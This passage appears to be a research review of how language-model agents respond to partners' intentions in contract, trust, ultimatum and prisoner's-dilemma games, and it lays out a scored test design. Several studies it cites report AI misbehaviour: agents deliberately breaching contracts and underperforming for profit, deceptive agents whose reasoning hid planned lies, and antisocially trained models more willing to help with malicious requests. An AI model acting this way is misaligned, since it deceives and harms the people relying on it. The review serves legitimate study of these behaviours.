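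Language-model agents also make mistakes when no experimenter flips their moves. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) examines agents that act as customers and suppliers under written contracts. When an agent broke a contract that its partner was honouring, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agent's reasoning and trading record and classified the breach as deliberate, a planning failure, or a misreading of the contract. In a deliberate breach, the agent knowingly underperformed for profit. In a planning failure, it intended to comply but lacked the goods or money, or acted differently from its own plan. The table covers the suppliers' first breaches.

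| Supplier | Breaches classified | Deliberate | Planning failure | Misread terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75 | 89% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 44 | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29 | 28% | 66% | 7% |

A breach is therefore stronger evidence of intent from some suppliers than from others. Breaches by the Gemini supplier were unintended 72% of the time, compared with about 11% for the Claude supplier. A customer who responds to intentions should be much more forgiving of the Gemini supplier, whereas one who copies the partner's last move would treat both suppliers alike. The model's role also matters. When the same three models acted as customers, between 90% and 96% of their classified breaches were deliberate, and none were planning failures.

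These figures describe why agents broke their contracts, not how their partners reacted, so they don't test reciprocity. They also depend on a single reading of each agent's written reasoning, which may not reveal its real plan. In the Gemma experiment, the deceptive agents' private reasoning gave no sign of the lies they were about to tell. The classification also left out 63 of the GPT customer's breaches, which had no usable reasoning.

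Some unintended breaches are constrained moves rather than accidents caused by execution noise. A supplier with no goods to deliver, for example, cannot honour the contract that week.

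## Language-model agents when the partner had no real choice

Nobody appears to have repeated the mini-ultimatum, random-wage or trembling-hand experiments with language models as players, and the closest studies don't compare trust a partner chose to show with trust the rules imposed. People reject an 8/2 offer less often when the proposer had nothing fairer to offer, but we don't know whether a language model would do the same. The nearest evidence comes from models that researchers trained to expect the worst, or the best, of people, in a trust game where a random device takes over one player's decision.

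### Games that almost make the comparison

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, included most of the elements needed to test intention-based reciprocity. Eight models from the GPT, LLaMA and Mistral families played as person B, who picks one of two divisions of points between A and B. In some games, the models were told that A had no choice. In others, A had first chosen to help or harm B.

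Leng and Yuan used the usual reciprocity measure, comparing how often B picked the option that was better for A after A had helped B and after A had harmed B. Most models gave responses consistent with reciprocity, but A acted freely in both cases, so the models could have been responding to A's intent or only to the outcome. The games in which A had no choice don't separate these explanations, because A does nothing to B in them. Separating them would require a condition in which A helps or harms B by the same amount but has no alternative.

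Other studies vary something other than whether the partner had a choice. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeats dictator games, in which the second player never moves. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes ultimatum and punishment games, but the partner always chooses freely. *Outraged AI* (2025) changes how unfair a division is and how much an onlooker must pay to punish it.

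A direct replication would also need new payoffs and a new cover story, because these experiments are famous. A model that reproduced the human rejection rates in the four mini-ultimatum games could be repeating a published result. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that steering models towards sadness or disgust made most of them reject more ultimatum offers, as those emotions do in people. The paper suggests that this agreement may reflect how often the game appears in training data.

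### A random device with the same record

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) studied whether training a model on text about people changes how it treats them. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model with public weights, on thousands of invented news articles, reports and forum threads about why people use AI assistants. The "prosocial" documents portrayed users as mostly trying to help others, and the "antisocial" ones as mostly exploiting others. The two sets otherwise covered the same tasks and settings. The researchers trained each version three times.

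The models then played a trust game. Each model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The experimenter triples that amount, and the other player may return some of it. Before deciding, the model sees a record of the other player's exchanges with earlier participants. In a reciprocal record, the other player returned substantial amounts, and in an exploitative record, very little. In the device version, a random device determines how much comes back, and the other player still keeps the rest. The device's record shows the same amounts as the player's record.

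The table gives the average amount sent after a record of ten exchanges.

| Record | Who decides the return | Prosocial model sends | Antisocial model sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | Person | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| Reciprocal | Random device | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Exploitative | Person | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Exploitative | Random device | $5.40 | $7.19 |

When a person and a device both had an exploitative record, the antisocial model sent the device about $7 more than the person, while the prosocial model sent it only about $1 more. An agent that responded only to the amounts in the record would have sent both the same amount. The source of a decision can therefore strongly affect how much a language model sends, at least after training that attributes bad motives to people.

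The result resembles the leniency people show when dice decide a partner's move, but it may have a different cause. The model moves first, and the record concerns other participants, so the model has suffered no harm to punish or excuse. It may instead be predicting how much money it will get back, taking a person's bad record as a sign of character and a device's as bad luck. It may also be sending money out of generosity, since the other player gets whatever the device doesn't return.

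The response to exploitation was also erratic. After three exploitative exchanges, both versions sent the person nothing. After ten, the prosocial model sent $4.30, although it had more evidence that the person would keep the money. A model that steadily updated its estimate of the other player's trustworthiness should not have sent more after ten exchanges than after three.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B. When the partner's record was exploitative, the antisocial version again sent more to a device ($3.50) than to a person ($1.50), but the difference was only $2, compared with $7 for Qwen. The prosocial version sent the device $6.50, so antisocial training made OLMo less trusting of devices too, whereas it had made Qwen more trusting of them. The claim that antisocial training creates distrust only of people therefore holds for Qwen but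 not for OLMo.

### Human and AI proposers

In several experiments, researchers tell a model whether its partner is a person or another AI. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) did this in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, using an ultimatum game with sums from $10 to $10,000. They asked six models for the smallest share a responder should accept. The model played for itself in half of the prompts and advised a person in the other half.

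The next table shows each model's average minimum and how many percentage points that minimum changed when the proposer was a person instead of an AI. The changes are estimated with a regression that controls for the size of the sum.

| Model | Average minimum share | Change when playing for itself | Change when advising a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | −9.8 | +7.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | +0.8 | 0.0 |
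| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | +43.5 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | −25.0 | +0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | +0.3 | +3.9 |

The sixth model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, had an average minimum of 16.5%, and its minimum was 6.5 points higher when the partner was a person. However, the regression does not include separate estimates for the model's two roles.

The models showed no consistent tendency to demand more from people or from AIs. When playing for itself, the small Llama model demanded far more from people than from AIs, while the large one demanded far less from people. Both differences almost disappeared when the models advised someone. GPT-5 mini would accept practically anything from anyone, as a player who cared only about money would.

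Even a consistent difference between responses to human and AI proposers would be weak evidence about the role of intentions, because the proposer chose freely in every prompt. Unlike a roll of a die, an AI's offer therefore signals good or bad will as much as a person's does. Changing the proposer from a person to an AI also changes much else, such as whether the proposer has any use for money and which norms of fairness seem to apply. The large Llama model might have accepted lower offers from people because it judged their motives kindly, or because it preferred people to have the money.

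An experimenter could separate these explanations by independently varying who receives the other share (a person or an AI) and what picks the division (that partner or a die). If a model treats people and AIs differently because of the motives it attributes to them, the difference should vanish when the die decides, whereas it should remain if it depends on who gets the money. Responders would also have to react to specific offers and see which other divisions were possible. Araujo and Uhlig asked for a minimum share in advance, so a model could not make an exception for a proposer who had nothing better to offer.

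The partner's identity also affected how much the model sent in the trust game. After ten reciprocal exchanges, the antisocial Qwen model sent $7.30 to someone described only as a person but $3.70 to someone described as a regular user of AI assistants, the group its training documents had maligned. Both partners had the same record and were equally free to return the money, so the difference came from the group's reputation.

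Generous offers from models can also be misleading. As proposers, some models offered well over half the money, and Araujo and Uhlig conclude in a revised version of their paper that these offers reflect the risk of rejection. In one case, Mistral advised keeping $1 and offering $9 to make acceptance as likely as possible. A responder who rewards kind intentions would have less reason to reward such an offer than its size suggests.

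### Verdicts on harm in stories

Researchers have more often asked models to judge harm than to respond to it. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked models and people whether the main character's act was permissible in 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers. For each feature of the stories, they calculated the average chance of a "yes" with the feature minus the average chance without it.

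ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first version of Claude judged harm much more permissible in stories where the victims would have suffered it anyway. The main character in these stories can still decide whether to act, so the result doesn't show that the models excuse someone who had no choice.

Another feature, closer to intent, is whether a death is the means of saving other people or a side effect that the rescuer foresees but doesn't need. People generally find the side effect more permissible, but none of the models showed a clear preference for it. This may be partly because the models failed to recognise the features. When the researchers asked one of the GPT-3.5 models to label the moral features, it was correct only 71% of the time.

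*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) crosses these two distinctions with a third, between causing harm and failing to prevent it. GPT-4 wrote the stories, but it could not reliably distinguish means from side effects, so the researchers had to supervise that stage.

These results come from models that are now several generations old, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether newer models judge accidental harm differently from intended harm. *OMIT the Action* (2026) tests whether models judge harmful actions differently from harmful omissions. That distinction is separate from intent, because an omission can be deliberate or accidental.

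*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) is closer to a game. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read about one player's action in a three-player interaction, along with the players' reputations, and labelled the action good or bad, 50 times per case. In one prompt, the cooperative action was to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden" for the group. Replacing "voluntarily" with a statement that the rules required the action would be a simple way to test whether models withhold credit for compulsory kindness, although the model would still be an onlooker with nothing to gain or lose.

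### Why a sound verdict may not guide a move

When a model learns that its partner's defection was an accident and is asked whether the partner was to blame, it loses nothing by answering "no", and the question directs its attention to intent. In the prisoner's dilemma of Rand and colleagues, acting on that answer would mean giving up 2 points in the next round, and the request for a move doesn't mention blame. The model may give more weight to points than to fairness, or it may not take the partner's intention into account at all.

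There is good evidence that models can have useful information about another player without acting on it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated games against an opponent who chose between two actions with fixed odds. The models had to infer the odds from earlier rounds. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the odds from each model's internal activations, and also asked the model to state them.

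In about 95% of games, the best reply to the odds decoded from the activations would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama 3.1 70B, acting on those odds would have achieved 96% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent. The model itself got only about a third of the way from random choice to the best possible play. Writing the decoded odds into the prompt changed the model's choices a lot but did not consistently improve its payoffs.

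The models also failed to make full use of the odds they stated. That comparison involved no classifier, so it avoids the objection that a classifier can find information in a network that the network never uses. A stronger reason for caution is that the prompt required a single letter with no explanation. A model that can reason before it moves may base its choices more closely on its beliefs. Also, the information hidden from the models was how often an opponent chose each action, not whether a particular action was deliberate.

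Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap in their trust game. When asked, the prosocial and antisocial models both predicted that sending $10 to an AI-assistant user with a reciprocal record would return about $15, but the prosocial model sent $8.60 and the antisocial one sent $3.70. If returns are proportional to the amount sent, a model maximizing its money based on its own prediction would have sent all $10.

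The models' judgments of intent also predicted their actions poorly. In a separate experiment, each model judged the intent behind 900 requests and, in another prompt, chose how much to help. The researchers scored the help from 0 for refusal to 1 for direct assistance.

| Type of request | Model | Attributed bad intent | Help score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Original | At most 2% | 0.87 |
| Benign | Antisocial | 78% | 0.79 |
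| Malicious | Original | At least 87% | 0.03 |
| Malicious | Antisocial | At least 87% | 0.27 |

The antisocial model was suspicious of most benign requests but helped with them nearly as much as the original did. It recognised malicious requests, yet was more willing than the original to assist with them. It refused far less often than one would expect from its judgments alone.

The gap also appears in medical decisions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked people and models about patients whose own behaviour had harmed their health. The models held these patients about as responsible as people did, but refused to act on that judgment when deciding about access to treatment. This may be a sensible principle, since a doctor can think a patient responsible and still treat them. A model in a game might likewise judge a defection deliberate and cooperate anyway on principle, so a mismatch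 between its judgment and its move isn't always a failure of reasoning.

Reasoning written immediately before a choice seems to be more informative than a separate verdict. Leng and Yuan found that it reliably predicted their models' choices, and that mentions of fairness or altruism made a generous choice more likely. The reasoning could still be wrong. In one example they print, a model chose 200 points for itself and 600 for its partner over 400 for itself and 200 for its partner. Its stated reason was that this option leaned towards equity, but the option it rejected was more equal.

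## Building and scoring an intention test for a language-model agent

The explicit-intentions design that Rand and colleagues used with people also works for a language model, because an experimenter can write both the partner's intended move and its actual move into the prompt. The experimenter can also add rounds in which a random device chooses the partner's move, or in which the rules restrict the partner's options, to see how the model responds when the partner has little or no choice.

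### The prompts

Every prompt starts with the same rules, in which V and K are the cooperative options:

> You and another player can change each other's points. Your options are V and W. V takes 2 points from you and gives the other player 3. W changes nothing. The other player's options are K and M. K takes 2 points from them and gives you 3. M changes nothing. A computer carries out each choice, but one time in eight, at random, it carries out that player's other option instead. Only the option it carries out affects points. About half of all players choose K.

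One of nine descriptions of the partner's move follows.

| Condition | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Intended C, realised C | The other player chose K. The computer carried out K. |
| Intended C, realised D | The other player chose K. The computer carried out M. |
| Intended D, realised C | The other player chose M. The computer carried out K. |
| Intended D, realised D | The other player chose M. The computer carried out M. |
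| Random device, C | The other player had no say. A coin toss picked K. The computer carried out K. |
| Random device, D | The other player had no say. A coin toss picked M. The computer carried out M. |
| Forced C | The rules allowed the other player to choose only K. The computer carried out K. |
| Forced D | The rules allowed the other player to choose only M. The computer carried out M. |
| Better of two bad options | The rules allowed the other player to choose only M or N. N takes 2 points from you and gives them 1. They chose M. The computer carried out M. |

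The ending determines whether the game is one-shot or repeated. The one-shot version ends:

> You now choose once, and then the game is over. You will not meet this player again. Reply with V or W.

The repeated version ends:

> That was the previous round, in which you chose V and the computer carried out V. After every round there is a 7 in 8 chance of another round with the same player. A new round has started. Reply with V or W.

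The test has nine one-shot prompts and eighteen repeated ones. In half of the repeated prompts, the model's own previous choice is W. The experimenter records the option the model chooses, before any flip.

The rules include the fact that half of all players choose K, so that K is equally likely from a person and a coin. Falk and colleagues matched their dice to human choices for the same reason. The last row of the table tests whether the model cooperates more after a bad move when the alternative was worse. The partner gave up a point by choosing M over N, so a model that responds to intent should cooperate more than after a forced M. Seeing N might also make M look better by comparison, and a coin toss between M and N would control for that.

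Experimental economists try not to deceive participants. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to studies of models. The experimenter can make most of the prompt true by having simple programs play the partner's side, with real random flips. Only one round in sixteen will be an accidental defection, so collecting 100 of them takes about 1,600 rounds. The programs can play these in advance, and the experimenter can then show the model a balanced selection. In the repeated version, the experimenter still has to invent the model's own previous move, as Pal and colleagues did in their experiments.

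### From four rates to two weights

Let q(i,o) be the rate at which the model cooperates after intended move i and realised move o. The two weights are

Intention weight = ½ [q(C,C) + q(C,D) − q(D,C) − q(D,D)]

Outcome weight = ½ [q(C,C) + q(D,C) − q(C,D) − q(D,D)]

The intention weight is the average change in the agent's cooperation when the partner's intended move changes from defection to cooperation while the realised move stays the same. The outcome weight is the average change when the realised move changes from defection to cooperation while the intended move stays the same.

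Suppose a model cooperates at these invented rates: 0.95 after deliberate cooperation, 0.70 after accidental defection, 0.30 after accidental cooperation and 0.10 after deliberate defection. Then

Intention weight = ½ (0.95 + 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.625

Outcome weight = ½ (0.95 + 0.30 − 0.70 − 0.10) = 0.225

This model responds to both moves, but almost three times as strongly to the intended one.

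The intention and outcome weights add up to q(C,C) − q(D,D), here 0.85. In a game without errors, this sum is the reciprocity index from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The intention weight minus the outcome weight equals q(C,D) − q(D,C), here 0.40, so the two mismatched cells determine how the sum is split between the weights.

The next table gives the scores of some simple agents.

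| Agent | q(C,C) | q(C,D) | q(D,C) | q(D,D) | Intention weight | Outcome weight | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-move copier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Intention reciprocator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tolerant player | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Punitive player | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
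| Model in the example | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.025 |

The tolerant and punitive players have the same two weights, although the tolerant player forgives both kinds of accident and the punitive player forgives neither. An agent that copies half the time and responds to intent the other half also has these weights. The last column, the *interaction*, distinguishes the three. It equals ½ [q(C,C) + q(D,D) − q(C,D) − q(D,C)], which is negative if one good sign is enough for cooperation and positive if the agent needs both. An unconditional defector would have the same zeros as the unconditional cooperator, so researchers should also publish the four rates.

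Comparing rates avoids a problem with counting matches. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, call a player "emulative" to the extent that its moves match the opponent's previous ones. An unconditional cooperator copies nothing, but it would score 0.9 on that measure against an opponent who cooperates 90% of the time.

The rounds with a coin help explain the outcome weight. Suppose the model in the example cooperates 55% of the time after the coin picks K and 35% after it picks M. The gap of 0.20 is close to the model's outcome weight of 0.225, so the model seems to respond to the payoffs whether the partner or the coin caused them. A gap near zero would suggest it responds to outcomes only when the partner had some control over them, as Cushman and colleagues propose for people. Many people respond to bad luck, so an outcome weight above zero is not a failure in itself.

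As a rough human benchmark, the cooperation rates in Rand and colleagues' experiment imply an intention weight of about 0.8 and an outcome weight of about 0.07 at the lower benefit-to-cost ratio. The intention weight probably overstates how strongly people respond to a partner's intention, because cooperative partners were more often in matches that were already going well. An experimenter can avoid this bias by assigning the histories.

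### Copied labels and suggestive words

The prompts above give the two players different letters, so the model has to use the payoffs to work out which of its options corresponds to the partner's. If both players chose between K and M, a program that repeated whichever letter followed "the other player chose" would have an intention weight of 1. Renaming the options for both players would not reveal the copying, because the repeated letter would still stand for the same kind of move.

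A model could still get the right answer by matching the first option on one list to the first on the other. To prevent this, W should be the cooperative option in half of the prompts, while K keeps its meaning. Half of the prompts should also report the realised move before the intended one, in case the model responds to whichever move comes first or last.

The experimenter can also show intent without naming an intended move. The partner could choose between two boxes, one that produces K seven times in eight and one that produces M seven times in eight. The odds are the same as in the main test, but the model has to infer the partner's intention from the odds, as responders did in the three-dice game. But people see an unlucky lottery result as more intentional than an error, so the two versions may not give the same weights.

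The word "accident" causes a different problem because it may prompt a model to forgive a defection regardless of the facts. Suppose a copier, which otherwise repeats its partner's realised move, cooperates 60% of the time after a defection that the prompt calls an accident. If only accidental defections carry that word, the copier's intention weight rises from 0 to 0.3 and its outcome weight falls from 1 to 0.7.

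The sample wording avoids "accident", "mistake" and "error", and reports only what the player chose and what the computer did. A separate check is to add the sentence "Accidents happen in this game" to all four crossed conditions. This sentence adds no facts, because the rules already give the flip rate. If it makes the model cooperate more after deliberate defections too, the word "accidents" is itself affecting the model's choices. The warning about mistakes may have affected GPT-4 in the same way.

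### Selfish play and prompts that demand it

A model that maximizes only its own points can have a high intention weight in the repeated game, where a partner's intention helps predict its next move. In the one-shot game, it should always defect, so both weights should be zero. But the one-shot prompts also remove the shared history, which could contribute to any difference between the two versions. For a closer comparison, the experimenter can keep the repeated prompt and replace the chance of another round with a statement that the new round is the last. If the intention weight then falls to zero, the model was probably responding to intention to gain points in later rounds.

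Zero weights in the one-shot game can also hide a response to intent. A model may judge the partner correctly but be unwilling to give up 2 points for anyone. Raising the partner's gain from 3 points to 8 makes cooperation more attractive. Another option is to let the model add or remove up to 3 of the partner's points without changing its own score. A model that always cooperates has the opposite problem, and making it give up more points to cooperate may solve it.

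The sample prompts don't give the model a goal, because doing so can change the result. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defected almost every time. Adding instead a sentence that instructed the model to exploit the other agent had a similar effect on all five models they tested. If the prompt includes a goal like these, weights near zero may only show that the model followed instructions.

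Personas can have even less predictable effects. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, each agent received a line describing it as cooperative or selfish. When no payoff in the prompt was above 1, all five models cooperated more if they were described as selfish. The main test should therefore leave personas out.

### Famous games and misunderstood rules

A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may play from memory and ignore the payoffs in the prompt. A simple check, used in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, is to swap the payoffs of the two options. When the prompt named the game, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo never defected in the first round under either set of payoffs. The next table shows how often they chose Y, the option that replaced "defect", when the prompt used neutral wording.

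| Model | Original payoffs | Swapped payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 25% | 70% |
| Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | 11% | 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo, answering directly | 0% | 90% |

Neutral labels made both models much more responsive to the payoffs, although GPT-4o still called one option "cooperation" in its reasoning. Newer models may recognise the game even more easily, so an intention test should include its own swap of the payoffs between labels. If the rules change so that W, instead of V, takes 2 points from the model and gives its partner 3, a model that follows the rules should switch from V to W.

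A model that doesn't rely on textbook answers may still misread the prompt. Fontana and colleagues tested for this in three 100-round games by asking models at every round about the rules, the moves in particular rounds and the running totals. The models, now several generations old, mostly scored between 80% and 100%. With an earlier prompt that left out the running totals, Llama 2 did noticeably worse on questions that required counting or adding up the history. Including the totals in the prompt solved much of the problem.

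An intention test needs a few questions of its own:

- Which option did the other player choose?
- Which option did the computer carry out?
- Could the other player have stopped the computer from carrying out M?
- How many points did you gain or lose from the other player's move?

The third question checks whether the model understands that the partner could not have prevented the flip. A model that misses this may blame the partner for carelessness, and its low intention weight would then come from a misunderstanding. The experimenter should ask these questions in separate calls, because asking about the partner's choice just before the model moves could draw its attention to intent.

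An agent's explanation of its move is no substitute for the move itself when scoring the test. In the version of Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiment with one earlier round of history, many agents that had just defected against a cooperator gave "repair trust" as the reason for their decision about apologising. Both players cooperated next in about 74% of those cases when the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, but only about 23% when they ran on Mistral Large 3.

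### Agents that repeat their own last move

An agent's own last move may affect its next move more than anything its partner did. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* measured both effects in 2,000 ten-round games per model, with each model playing a copy of itself. The effect of the partner's last move is the usual reciprocity measure, averaged over the agent's own last move. The effect of the agent's own last move is calculated the same way, with the two last moves swapped.

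| Model | Partner's last move | Own last move |
|---|---|---|
| Last-move copier (by definition) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 |

All five models' moves were more closely related to their own last move than to their partner's, though the difference was small for Claude. None of the models came close to always copying its partner's last move.

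These figures don't prove that an agent's last move caused its next one. The study calculated them for each combination of model, payoff scale and language, but pooled agents with different personas. If half of a group cooperates in 90% of rounds and the other half in 10%, regardless of earlier moves, an agent that has just cooperated probably belongs to the first half and will probably cooperate again. The pooled effect of the last move would then be 0.64. Pooling could explain much of Qwen's score, since the persona changed its cooperation rate by 68 to 91 percentage points, depending on the payoff scale.

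An agent that repeats its own moves can also appear to respond to its partner's intentions. Suppose it cooperated in 90% of the rounds in which its partner meant to cooperate and in 20% of those in which its partner meant to defect. If it now repeats its last move every time, its intention weight is 0.7, even though it ignores the partner's intentions.

The repeated prompts avoid both problems because the experimenter sets the model's last move and varies it independently of the partner's. Any difference between the model's responses to prompts with V as its previous choice and those with W is an effect of the stated history. An agent that only repeats itself would have an intention weight of zero. The experimenter should calculate the two weights separately for each previous choice, because a model might excuse a partner's accident only if the model itself had cooperated.

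### Claims of accident that may be false

The prompts so far give the partner's actual choice. To test whether the model accepts any excuse, regardless of the evidence for it, the experimenter can write further prompts that leave out the choice and include only the move the computer carried out, M, and the partner's message, "I chose K." The experimenter then varies the evidence that the message is true.

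One version adds a record of the partner's honesty:

> In 40 earlier rounds, this player chose K 20 times and M 20 times. After choosing K, they always said so. After choosing M, they claimed to have chosen K in 2 of the 20 rounds.

In the other version, the partner made the false claim in 18 of the 20 rounds. The two records contain the same number of cooperative choices and differ only in honesty. Without a message, a defection by this partner has a 12.5% chance of being an accident. When the partner sends the excuse, the chance rises to 59% for the mostly honest partner and 14% for the habitual liar.

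A model whose forgiveness depends on evidence should cooperate more with the honest partner. If it forgives both partners equally often, and more often than when there is no message, the excuse alone is enough to produce forgiveness. A third version can include both the message and a statement that the player chose M. A model that still forgives the defection is giving more weight to the partner's words than to the facts in the prompt.

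The experiment by Arechar and colleagues suggests testing a first excuse separately from later ones. Players admitted about 60% of their deliberate defections overall, but only 49% of their first defections in a match at the lower benefit-to-cost ratio and 45% at the higher one. They were therefore more likely to lie about a first defection than a later one, although a partner with a clean record may seem more believable.

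### Repeated sampling and uncertainty

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so estimating each rate takes many separate calls, with no memory of earlier ones. Ufeoshi and colleagues ran each condition ten times, Pal and colleagues 50 times, and Wang and colleagues 100 times. A model that cooperates in all of ten runs could have a true cooperation rate as low as 72% (the lower end of a 95% interval), compared with 96% for a model that cooperates in all of 100.

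The standard error of either weight is

½ √[Σ q(1 − q)/n]

where the sum covers the four cells and n is the number of runs in each. For the model in the worked example, 100 runs per cell give a standard error of 0.037. The 95% intervals are about 0.55 to 0.70 for the intention weight and 0.15 to 0.30 for the outcome weight. With ten runs per cell, the interval for the outcome weight would run from about −0.01 to 0.46, so the experimenter couldn't rule out that the model ignores outcomes. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 in either direction takes about 215 runs per cell.

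These calculations treat every run as independent evidence, but a hundred runs of one prompt mainly show how the model responds to that prompt. Writing ten versions of the text and running each ten times is better. Suppose the model always cooperates in seven versions and never in the other three. The interval for its cooperation rate is 60% to 78% if the runs are treated as 100 independent answers, but 40% to 89% if they are treated as ten versions. The wider interval is a fairer estimate of how the model would respond to a new wording. To get an interval for the weights, the experimenter can repeatedly draw whole versions at random, with replacement, and recalculate the weights each time.

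The size of the payoffs in the prompt can also affect a model's choices. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* multiplied all the payoffs by the same factor, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Across the ten scales, Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged only from 37% to 45%. The intention test should therefore use at least two payoff scales, such as the original points and ten times as many. If the weights differ greatly between scales, neither result should be generalized to the model as a whole.

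The format of the answer can also affect the result. Wang and colleagues compared open answers with multiple choice in four models and found significant changes in about half of the games they tested. Researchers can check for this in an intention test by asking for a single letter in some runs and for reasoning followed by a letter in others, and reporting the weights for each format.

Some replies will contain no usable choice. Counting them as defections would distort the weights if the model refused to answer more often after some partner moves, such as deliberate defections. The experimenter should leave these replies out and report how many there were in each condition. Only four of the twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed did this.

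### What each pattern of results would show

The conclusions in this table hold only if the model answered the comprehension questions correctly and the intervals are narrow enough to support the pattern.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Outcome weight near 1, intention weight near 0, and the same response to coin tosses and forced moves | The model behaves like a last-move copier. Different payoffs are still needed to rule out a concern for equal outcomes. |
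| Both weights near 0, with cooperation almost always | The model cooperates unconditionally. Its forgiveness of accidents is not evidence that it responds to intent. |
| Both weights near 0, with defection almost always | The model may be selfish, or cooperating may cost too much for its view of the partner to affect its move. |
| High intention weight in the repeated game, but none in the one-shot game or an announced last round | The model uses intentions when they could affect its future points, as a selfish planner would. |
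| High intention weight in the one-shot game, with different letters for each player and neutral wording | The model responds to intent without a future reward. The cause could be a concern for fairness, a learned norm or a habit from repeated games. |
| High intention weight only when both players' options have the same letters | The model probably copies the label of the intended move. |
| Both weights near 0.5 | The interaction shows whether the model is tolerant (negative), punitive (positive) or a mixture (near 0). |
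| Positive outcome weight, but little difference between the two coin results | The model responds to outcomes mainly when the partner had some control over them. |
| More cooperation when the partner chose M over N than when the rules forced M | The partner's alternatives matter. If a coin toss between M and N has the same effect, the cause is comparison with N and not intent. |
| Equal forgiveness of excuses from honest and dishonest partners | The model responds to the excuse and not to the evidence for it. |
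| Large changes in the weights with the payoff scale, the wording or the answer format | The result applies to particular prompts and does not describe the model in general. |
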